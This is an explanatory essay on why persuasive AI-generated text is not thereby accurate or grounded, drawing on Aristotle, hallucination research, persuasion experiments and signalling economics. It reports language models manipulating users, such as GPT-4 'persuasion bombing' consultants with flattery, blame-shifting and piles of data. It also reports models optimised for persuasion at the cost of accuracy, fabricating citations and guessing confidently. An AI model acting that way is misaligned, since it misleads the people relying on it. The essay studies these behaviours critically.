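# Persuasiveness and accuracy in AI-generated text, and why the text alone does not tell them apart

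## What persuasive force, accuracy and grounding mean

Large language models are computer programs that write text on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use them, as do the AI summaries above Google's search results. People ask these systems about medicines and politics, and some act on the answers without checking them. Researchers have therefore measured how convincing such text is and how often it is true. A text can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

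Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take for a headache. The first gets this answer: "Take one or two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours. Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If the pain lasts longer than three days, speak to a pharmacist." The second gets this one: "Take one or two 500 mg tablets, four to six hours apart. Do not go above twelve tablets in 24 hours. If you still have pain after three days, ask a pharmacist." The answers match in length, order, tone and number of figures. But the usual adult maximum is eight tablets, or 4 grams, a day. Twelve tablets contain 6 grams, which can damage the liver. The wrong figure is also consistent with the rest of the second answer, since two tablets every four hours makes twelve a day.

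*Persuasive force* is the power of a text to change what its readers believe. Aristotle traced it to the argument, the apparent character of the speaker and the emotions of the audience (logos, ethos and pathos). *Accuracy* is whether the statements in the text are true. *Grounding* is whether the system produced the text from evidence that supports it, rather than guessing or inventing it. The two paracetamol answers probably have about the same persuasive force, but only the first is accurate. Their grounding is unknown. The first might come from a patient leaflet the system retrieved, or from a guess that happened to be right.

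### How the three come apart

Users can easily get a language model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A few hundred more attempts would probably have produced the right date, and that answer would have been accurate but ungrounded. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, calls this a "lucky hallucination".

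Researchers usually call a model's inventions "hallucinations", but the term does not distinguish inaccurate text from ungrounded text. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods and note that other researchers use it for text not grounded in the training data or the user's request. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "factuality" errors, which contradict the real world, from "faithfulness" errors, which depart from the material the model was given, and finds that researchers have not yet agreed on one set of categories.

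The AI summaries that Google places above its search results often give accurate answers without visible support, and millions of people use them. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a test of these summaries by the startup Oumi. Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through the system in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Google objected that the question set contained errors and did not resemble what people really search for. Both objections cast more doubt on the level of accuracy than on the finding that accuracy rose while support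 fell.

Oumi measured something slightly different from grounding. Grounding concerns how the system arrived at a text, which outsiders can seldom observe, but they can check whether a cited source supports the text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this check precisely. A statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, though the reader has to do the subtraction.

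The test leaves open whether *P* is right, and Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of sources to other measures. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's summary listed Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the championship. The blog post did support that summary. In a more worrying medical case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and preprints (papers posted before any review). In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalled the clues she had left for careful readers, including a methods section that declared the whole paper made up. Smithsonian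 magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that Google's Gemini nevertheless described bixonimania as a condition caused by too much blue light. Gemini's output was based on a source, but on a careless reading of it.

A link to a good source does not guarantee that a statement is accurate. The Star reports that when someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered in its summary that there was no record of his induction, even though the summary linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him.

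Persuasive force varies independently of accuracy and grounding. Karpowicz imagines asking a model about the outcome of trade talks when its training covered the talks but not their result. The honest answer is that the two countries were negotiating and that the outcome is unknown. An invented answer is that they reached a comprehensive agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%. Karpowicz expects readers to find the honest answer irritating and the invented one satisfying. He did not test this on readers, but it describes a familiar way for accurate text to fail to convince. False text can also fail to convince. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and read in the summary that there were no credible reports of any death. He was more confused than convinced, because a newspaper headline about the death appeared directly underneath.

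Text can persuade people even when much of it is false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about political issues. One of the two most persuasive models was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told it to argue from facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims passed a fact-check, compared with 78% under other instructions.

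### How researchers measure persuasive effect

*Persuasive effect* measures persuasive force as the change a text or conversation makes in readers' stated beliefs, compared with a control group or with the readers' own earlier answers. Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual procedure in experiments with 76,977 participants and 707 issues. Participants first rated their agreement with three statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then talked for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants then rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the first group's average final rating minus the control group's. It was 8.3 percentage points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible and 10.6 for models told to supply facts and evidence.

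The control group accounts for the drift in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) uses an unrelated paragraph for this instead. Each of its 7,996 readers read five paragraphs, one of which was informational writing on an unrelated subject, and rated a proposition before and after each one. The change in ratings after the unrelated paragraph shows how much change to expect from the procedure alone. The researchers counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction the paragraph argued for.

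An average effect of 10 points could come from many people who moved a little or from a few who moved a lot. The effect also fades. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of it remained. A shift in stated belief is a poor predictor of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. Information about the issue, which had changed attitudes the most, increased signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

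Many studies ask readers how convincing they found a message instead of comparing their views before and after reading it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such ratings as a common stand-in for actual persuasion. They are easy to collect, but *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that readers can rate a message as very persuasive and keep their own view. Someone who already agreed with a leaflet, for example, may rate it highly without changing their mind. Even if the readers who give high ratings are also the ones who change their minds, the higher-rated of two messages may still persuade people less. A finding that readers "rated AI text as more persuasive" therefore does not establish that the text persuaded them more.

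### Accuracy of claims and accuracy of conclusions

Claim-level accuracy is the share of a text's factual claims that are true. Conclusion-level accuracy is whether the text's overall conclusion is true.

The second paracetamol answer is right about the size of the dose, the gap between doses and the pharmacist, but its fourth claim, which answers the person's question, is dangerously wrong. Someone can also defend a true conclusion with bad evidence, or mislead using only true statements, which is called paltering. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy claim by claim and found that 81% of the models' claims were accurate. That figure does not establish whether the political positions were right, and for many of them no fact-checker could determine that.

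### How language models produce text

Developers first train a language model on a vast collection of writing, in a stage called *pretraining*, until it predicts well which word is likely to come next. To write, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It bases these probabilities on patterns it learned in training.

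Some patterns are far easier to pick up than others. Grammar and spelling recur in every document, while a private person's birthday may appear once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this difference into a theorem. They imagine a mixed pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort it: whatever the model finds probable enough goes on the valid side. Up to some correction terms, which are small for facts such as birthdays,

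(rate of errors when writing) ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes when sorting).

Where the facts follow no pattern, sorting true statements from false ones is little better than guessing, so the right-hand side is large. In a simplified setting, the rate of invented facts is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result holds even when the training text contains no errors. It applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training can lower the rate.

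A sentence can be fluent while the fact in it is invented. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. The replies were a statistical term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of ignorance.

Many systems now use *retrieval*, which means they search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. Google told the New York Times that retrieval makes its summaries more accurate than its Gemini 3 model is alone. In the company's own test, the model alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time. A model can still contradict the documents it is given, as the Yo-Yo Ma answer shows.

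*Post-training* is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Developers often use people's ratings of its answers for this. People can't rate millions of answers by hand, so developers may train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will rate highly, and use its predictions to select or train the assistant's output. Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's belief. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted shift. On open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points, with no detectable gain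 in persuasion. How well reward-model selection works doesn't settle whether it is honest persuasion or manipulation.

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models also reward guessing. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who select models by such scores end up with models that guess confidently. On one standard test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong but still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

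*AI judges*, language models that grade the output of other models, do much of this scoring. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes them as a cheap substitute for human graders and warns that judges trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases. Some judges can search the web, including the one that Hackenburg and colleagues used to check 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect. A judge without search has only the text to go on, as does a person who reads an answer without looking anything up. Can either tell from the text whether a convincing answer is also accurate, and if not, what else would they need?

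## Logos, ethos and pathos in AI-generated text

An answer's text gives the reader reasons, a tone and an impression of the writer. Aristotle described these as three means of persuasion in the *Rhetoric*, his fourth-century BC treatise on public speaking, and researchers who study AI persuasion still use his categories. He also described a separate group of proofs that the speaker does not create, and grounding belongs in that group.

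### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in a given case. A speech can persuade through its argument (*logos*), which he describes as "the proof, or apparent proof" that its words provide. It can persuade through the speaker's character (*ethos*), if it makes the audience find him credible. It can also persuade through the audience's emotions (*pathos*), because people judge differently when they are pleased and friendly than when they are pained and hostile.

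An "apparent proof" is an argument that looks like a proof but isn't one. Such arguments persuade people, and Aristotle thought students of rhetoric should learn to tell them from real proofs. He believed that true things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". Researchers have since tested this expectation on language models.

Everyday arguments usually leave out a premise. A speaker who wanted to show that Dorieus had won a contest with a crown as its prize only had to say that he had won at the Olympic games, because everybody knew what the prize was. Aristotle calls this kind of argument an *enthymeme*. It works because the audience supplies the missing premise, and they can supply a false one as easily as a true one.

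Many arguments also rest on signs. In Aristotle's example, a fever is a certain sign of illness, because anyone who has one is ill. Fast breathing is a weaker sign of fever, because a person can breathe fast without one. The features that make AI text convincing, such as figures, technical vocabulary and citations, are signs of the weaker sort. They suggest that the writer knows the subject, and in human writing they often go with knowledge because they take work to produce, but a language model can produce them without that work.

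### Proofs that the speaker does not make

Aristotle says that witnesses, written contracts and evidence given under torture are "not supplied by the speaker but are there at the outset". A speaker can use them well or badly but cannot invent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), in its outline of Book I, chapter 15, adds laws and oaths and calls all five "artless" means of persuasion, since they do not come from the art of rhetoric. Other writers call them "non-technical".

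Grounding is of this second kind. If a chatbot takes a paracetamol dose from a patient leaflet, the leaflet existed before the answer and does not depend on what the chatbot writes. If the chatbot guessed the dose, rewording the answer cannot make the leaflet its source.

AI-generated text can seem to offer a non-technical proof, meaning evidence the speaker did not create, when it only describes one. A litigant with a contract could show it to the judges, but a chatbot's user often gets only a sentence the model has written about a document.

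A reference to a paper that nobody wrote can have an author, a title and a year like any other, so a reader has to look for the paper to find out whether it exists. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes how KPMG had to withdraw a long report on AI agents that it had published in October 2025. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, had analysed the report and its 45 citations and found AI-generated fabrications and mangled references. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) points out that the KPMG report was about how useful AI is. According to *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026), Accenture faced a similar accusation in November 2026 over a research paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

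A genuine non-technical proof can still be unreliable. Witnesses sometimes lie, and Google's summary cited a real blog post in which Germain had made up the hot-dog-eating championship.

### What each appeal looks like in AI text

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace an old boiler, and it replies: "You're right to sort this out before winter. A repair would cost about £640 and a new boiler about £2,300, a difference of £1,660. The new boiler would save you about £210 a year in gas, so it would pay back the difference in just under eight years. I left out the annual service earlier and have now corrected that, but it doesn't change the result. Next, we can compare models."

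The logos of this reply consists of its figures, comparison and steps. An honest and competent heating engineer would work out the £210 from the household's gas bills and the efficiency of the two boilers. A language model can write the same figure because sentences about new boilers often mention a saving of roughly that size. The comparison suggests that the writer examined both options on equal terms, but a model can write both sides without information about either.

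The steps are correct, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it, but this doesn't check the annual saving. If the true saving were £70 a year, the steps would still be correct, but the new boiler would take almost 24 years to pay back the difference. The argument is also an enthymeme. A payback time of eight years favours replacement only if the new boiler lasts longer than that, which most readers will assume without noticing.

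Numbered steps have the same weakness. When an engineer writes them, their order usually reflects experience of doing the job. A model can learn the format from manuals and recipes and apply it to a procedure that would not work. It can also learn the form of a payback calculation from the many documents that contain one, but this household's gas bill is probably in none of them.

Ethos comes partly from sounding like an expert. People normally learn the vocabulary of a trade along with the trade, so someone who talks easily about heat exchangers has probably worked with them. But a language model learns the vocabulary from text alone.

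Visible calculations add to the impression of competence. When a person shows their working, others can check it for mistakes, which is a good reason to trust that person. A model generates its working in the same way as the rest of its text, and it may have reached the answer differently. Citations normally indicate that the writer has read the works cited, but the KPMG report shows that they can indicate little when a model has written them.

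In the sentence about the annual service, the model admits a minor error. From a careful engineer, that admission would suggest that they had rechecked the whole estimate, but a model can write it without rechecking anything. It also draws attention to a cost that doesn't matter, while the doubtful £210 stays unchanged. A reader may well trust the £210 more after reading the admission.

Aristotle wanted ethos to come from the speech itself, not from what people already thought of the speaker. But readers bring opinions about AI to what they read, and these affect how much it persuades them. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each person's initial view, but some people believed they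 were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

Tomaino's explanation for this effect is not greater trust in AI, but that people see little point in arguing with it and, without their own counterarguments, are more open to the other side. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought that its position was fixed in advance or that it could not really hold an opinion. So part of a text's persuasive effect can come from its label.

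The pathos in the boiler reply is mild. "You're right to sort this out before winter" would be evidence that the customer is right if it came from an adviser who also tells customers when they are wrong. The word "we" suggests a shared interest in the result, which a fitter has if the customer can call them back when the boiler fails, but the chatbot does not. Reassurance such as "this is a common fault and easy to fix" normally indicates that somebody has assessed the fault, but a chatbot can generate it about a boiler that nobody has looked at.

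Aristotle had misgivings about pathos. He wrote that moving a judge to anger, envy or pity was like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approved of courts that banned talk about anything but the facts of the case. That ban would not apply neatly to AI text, because one feature often serves several appeals. The £210 is a reason to replace the boiler, and it also makes the writer look well informed and the decision feel safe.

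### How often the appeals appear in everyday answers

Most experiments on AI persuasion instruct the model to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined how models respond without that instruction. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model played the user in 15 different styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. Five models wrote the other side, once with a plain instruction to give the next reply and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 simulated conversations (40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 instructions).

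Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies given under the plain instruction, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. It labelled 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments as using "logical appeal". The human commenters relied more on negative emotions and testimony from non-experts, and only they made threats.

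Pathos depended on the topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The developer's choices seem to matter too, since Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than the average model, and Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion. The style of the simulated user made little difference. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies with logical appeals rose to 77.4%, and the share that encouraged the user to think the matter over fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%.

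The total of 7,654 out of 7,657 depends heavily on what counts as a persuasive technique. Gemini's instructions included an example in which an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counted as a logical appeal because it set out the reasoning step by step. One of the 40 questions asked why so many more people now develop gluten intolerance. By the nicotine example's standard, almost any helpful answer to that question would be a logical appeal.

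Individual labels were also unreliable. Two people annotated a small sample of the replies, and only about 58% of the techniques Gemini named matched something either of them had marked. Some of the difference between models and people may reflect length, since a long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment.

Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a message can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. They measured how often techniques occurred, and did not test whether readers changed their minds or whether the replies were true. Their finding that models lean towards logos fits the experiments on persuasive effect, in which information density is the strongest predictor of how much people change their views. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for instance, attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders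 to the greater amount of information it supplies.

### How good the arguments are

A count of logical appeals includes both real proofs and apparent ones. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, graded the quality of arguments instead. American students who compete in policy debate prepare "evidence cards" by marking the key points of a published text, choosing passages to read aloud and adding a title that sums up the argument. The researchers randomly picked 30 student cards on one debate topic and had a GPT-4 model make its own cards from the same source texts. They call the model GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in different places.

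They scored the cards from 0 to 2 on each of Aristotle's appeals. The students and the model did about equally well on ethos and pathos, but the students did clearly better on logos. The researchers also recorded how often particular features appeared:

| Feature of the card | Student cards | GPT-4o cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cites an expert | 70% | 67% |
| Cites an organisation, policy or law | 30% | 40% |
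| Uses a peer-reviewed source | 27% | 27% |
| Stresses a danger | 37% | 40% |
| Appeals to shared feelings or moral principles | 20% | 17% |
| States widely accepted facts | 20% | 47% |
| Reasons from cause to effect | 97% | 37% |
| Gives statistics | 17% | 17% |

The model's cards contained more facts than the students' cards but much less reasoning to connect them. Logical appeals were the models' most common technique in the Reddit comparison, but Wu and colleagues asked more of an argument than Poungpeth and colleagues did. For a top score on logos, a card had to be free of fallacies and have a precise summary. A card got the lowest score if its summary was inaccurate or its title contradicted the source. Nobody can apply those criteria without the source text, so the students' advantage was found using information that an ordinary reader of AI text does not have.

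The tie on ethos means less because both sides worked from the same texts, and the ethos score depended on whether the source was traceable and peer-reviewed. Aristotle would have counted a published source as a non-technical proof, since the speaker did not make it.

Length may explain part of the difference in logos. The students' passages for reading aloud averaged 67.4 words, compared with 24.3 for the model's, so they had more room for a chain of causes and effects. The sample was small and covered a single debate topic. Wu and colleagues did not test the cards on an audience, so they could not say which set would have persuaded more people.

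### What happens when users push back

A user who doubts an answer can question it in the same conversation. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants who did this in a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from Kellogg's business school at MIT. Employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies. Stackpole (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, so the 72 were probably the ones who tried to check the advice.

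GPT-4's replies used more kinds of persuasion as the consultants kept questioning its recommendation. At first the model repeated the recommendation with more statistics. The summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* mentions enough unrequested data and analysis to overwhelm the consultants. If a consultant pushed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the replies combined claims to credibility, restated arguments and friendly rapport. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

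They sorted the tactics by Aristotle's three appeals, and most features of the boiler reply appear in their examples. For ethos, GPT-4 apologised for errors while presenting them as minor, and showed the consultants its calculations. One apology shifted the blame to the user: "it seems you did not provide any financial data". For logos, it supported its first conclusion with comparisons and precise-looking figures, at the risk of relying on weak data. For pathos, it echoed the consultants' wording, agreed with them ("You are correct in your assessment") and used "we" when describing the work. According to Walsh, it kept pushing its suggestions even when they were wrong.

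Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, finds the study dated in both its theory of rhetoric, which comes from the ancient Greeks, and its choice of AI, a model from 2023. He is not sure the task had a correct answer. He points out that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's expert judgement, especially if the professor dismissed the defence as "persuasion bombing". He thinks the model did what its designers intended by responding as a person would when asked to validate an answer.

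The age of the theory matters little, because the researchers use Aristotle's terms mainly as labels for what they found in the replies. The age of the model is a better objection. Poungpeth and colleagues found clear differences in style between five newer models, so current systems may not respond to a challenge as GPT-4 did. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports the opposite behaviour in tests of seven models. Giving way to a mistaken user makes a model as poor a guide to the truth as defending a mistake does.

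Downes's doubt about the correct answer is the most serious objection. If several brands were reasonable investments, a model that kept defending one of them was not necessarily resisting correction. A good human adviser whose client asks "Are you sure?" will also give more figures and explain the reasoning again. The consultants had asked for justification, which requires more logos. Flattery and misplaced blame are harder to excuse this way.

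The conversation logs record what GPT-4 wrote after each challenge, but not what a control group would have concluded from a plain answer to the same question. The consultants also decided when to push back and how hard. Those who pushed hardest may have received the worst answers or may have been the most stubborn, and either could have affected the replies they got.

A cleaner experiment would use questions with known answers and have users challenge the model equally hard when it was right and when it was wrong. Users could treat escalation as evidence that the model was right if its replies escalated only in defence of correct answers, but not if they also escalated in defence of wrong ones.

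The researchers' advice to companies doesn't depend on the outcome of such an experiment. They recommend that employees check facts outside the chat window, against contracts, accounts and documents that the model did not write. They also recommend using separate AI systems, or "judge agents", to criticise the first model's output. Those judges need outside evidence too, because persuasive wording can sway them as well as consultants.

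## The argument that the text alone cannot show accuracy

Long before computers wrote text, people worried that a speaker could persuade without knowing the subject. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and used rhetoric alone to persuade those who had refused the doctor's medicine or surgery. Socrates gets him to admit that an orator is more persuasive than a doctor only with people who know no medicine. Since the orator knows none either, Socrates concludes, and Gorgias agrees, that "the ignorant is more persuasive with the ignorant than he who has knowledge".

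His patients did well if the doctor was right, but the same speech could have sold them a useless treatment. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer about medicine is often in their position. The reader makes a *text-only judgement* if they cannot consult sources, question the writer or test the claims. People who say that such a judgement cannot settle whether a text is accurate could mean any of these:

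- The *logical claim*: the words of a text do not fix whether a factual statement in it is true.
- The *informational claim*: in the texts people actually meet, surface features such as detail and polish carry little evidence of truth.
- The *practical claim*: readers with limited time and knowledge cannot extract what evidence there is.

One example can prove the logical claim. The informational claim depends on how writers and machines produce texts, and the practical claim depends on what readers know and how much time they have.

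### The words do not fix the truth

A chatbot tells a visitor to an island, "The last ferry back leaves at 18:40." On 1 October the ferry company switches to its winter timetable, and from then on the last ferry leaves at 17:55.

1. If the words of a text fixed whether it was true, a text could not go from true to false while its words stayed the same.
2. The ferry sentence was true on 30 September and false on 1 October, and its words stayed the same.
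3. So the words of a text do not always fix whether it is true.

Even if the sentence included the date, readers could not tell from the wording whether it was true. A philosopher might object that the undated sentence implicitly refers to the day on which someone uses it, so the September and October visitors receive different statements. "The last ferry back on 1 October leaves at 18:40" avoids this objection because it is false whenever anyone reads it. But the same sentence would have been true if the company had delayed its winter timetable by a week.

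The text alone also cannot show whether it is grounded in a source. Two chatbots could write the same paragraph about a small museum: "The museum opens from ten to five, Tuesday to Sunday. Last entry is at half past four." One might have retrieved the museum's website, while the other had no access to it and gave the hours that many museums keep, which happened to be right.

1. Grounding depends on how a system produced a text.
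2. One chatbot used the website and the other guessed, so only one of the paragraphs is grounded.
3. The paragraphs match letter for letter.
4. So no examination of the letters can reveal which paragraph is grounded.

Both paragraphs are accurate, so a visitor to this museum would do equally well with either. But at a museum with unusual hours, the chatbot that reads websites would probably be right and the one that guesses would be wrong.

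The philosopher Goldman (2001) describes a human version of this problem in *Experts*. A driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone nearby call out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses that reason on seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, even though the words have not changed.

All of this is equally true of human writing. A harbourmaster's notice can go out of date, yet people rely on such notices and are usually right to. The logical claim rules out certainty, but a reader with only the text might still have good reason to think it is probably accurate.

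### How much a convincing feature is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds:

odds that the text is true, after seeing a feature = odds before × (share of true texts with the feature ÷ share of false texts with the feature)

Imagine a reader who thinks that 80% of a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question are true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The reader then sees that the answer is detailed, orderly and confident. What that should do to the 80% depends on how common those features are in true and false answers. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

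| True texts with the features | False texts with the features | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |

If 90% of true texts and 30% of false ones have the features, a vague and muddled answer would lower the probability that it is true from 80% to 36%. If 95% of both have them, the probability stays at 80% whether the answer is muddled or polished.

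A reader can trust polished AI text and usually be right, yet learn nothing from the polish. If 80% of a model's answers are accurate, and 95% of both the accurate and the inaccurate answers are polished, a reader who believes every polished answer will be right 80% of the time. They would be right just as often if they believed every clumsy one. They are usually right because the model is usually accurate, though they may well credit their own judgement.

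Detail, order and confidence tend to occur together in AI text, so finding all three can be much weaker evidence of accuracy than if they were unrelated. If each were three times as likely in true texts as in false ones, and they occurred independently within each group, together they would raise the odds that a text is true from 4:1 to 108:1, or about 99%. Goldman makes the equivalent point about experts who agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. A second expert's agreement counts only if it is more likely when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Likewise, a confident tone adds no evidence to a detailed answer if detailed answers sound as confident when false as when true.

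The informational claim then rests on this argument:

1. A feature is evidence that a text is true only if it is more common in true texts than in false ones.
2. In human writing, detail, order and technical vocabulary were more common in true texts largely because careless or ignorant writers found them costly to produce.
3. A language model produces these features at about the same cost whether the text is true or false.
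4. So unless something else links the features to truth, they are about equally common in a model's true and false texts and carry little evidence.

Bayes' rule settles the point about what counts as evidence. The premise about cost comes from economics.

### Why careful prose was evidence

Employers can seldom observe how good an applicant is before hiring them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when employers can infer it from education. In a simplified version of its example, half the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2, and education doesn't change either value. Reaching education level *y* costs a weaker applicant *y* and a stronger one *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a level *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

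A weaker applicant will not get the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and a stronger applicant will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** lies between 1 and 2. At *y\** = 1.5, for example, the weaker applicant would have 0.5 left after paying for the education, so does better with the wage of 1. The stronger applicant would have 1.25 left, so does better by studying. The employer can therefore tell them apart by their certificates, even if the courses taught them nothing useful.

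This works only because the certificate costs weaker applicants more. If it cost everyone 0.1, everyone would get one, and an employer who paid each holder 2 would soon find that holders were worth 1.5 on average.

A clear and detailed account of how to repair a boiler used to signal knowledge, much as Spence's certificate signals ability. A heating engineer could write one in an hour. Someone who knew nothing about boilers would have had to study first or risk obvious mistakes, and few people would study just to write a false account. Either of them can now get such an account from a language model in seconds. Inventing a figure takes the model no more work than giving a correct one, and may take less, since the system may have to search for the correct figure.

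*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and a tailored proposal predicted that the worker would complete the job. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 reduction in the bid, when the bids studied ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. Galdin and Silbert also fitted a model like Spence's to the earlier data and simulated the market without the signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

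*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.8 million bids on the same site from the months around April 2023, when the site launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter at one click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which those were. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with hearing back rose by 22%. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, which may explain why tailoring became less useful for telling good candidates from bad ones.

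Tailoring in a letter is a sign of ability, not of truth, so these studies support the informational claim only by analogy. The harm to employers is also uncertain, because Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, and Galdin and Silbert's figures come from a simulation. Both studies still support the premise about effort, since tailoring lost much of its value as evidence once anyone could produce it effortlessly, and employers turned to information outside the letter.

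### When costless words are informative

People also learn from messages that cost nothing to send, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. If a friend says that the shop is closed, most people don't walk there to check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled costless messages, which economists call *cheap talk*, from someone who knows more than the listener. They found that such messages are more informative the closer the two parties' interests are.

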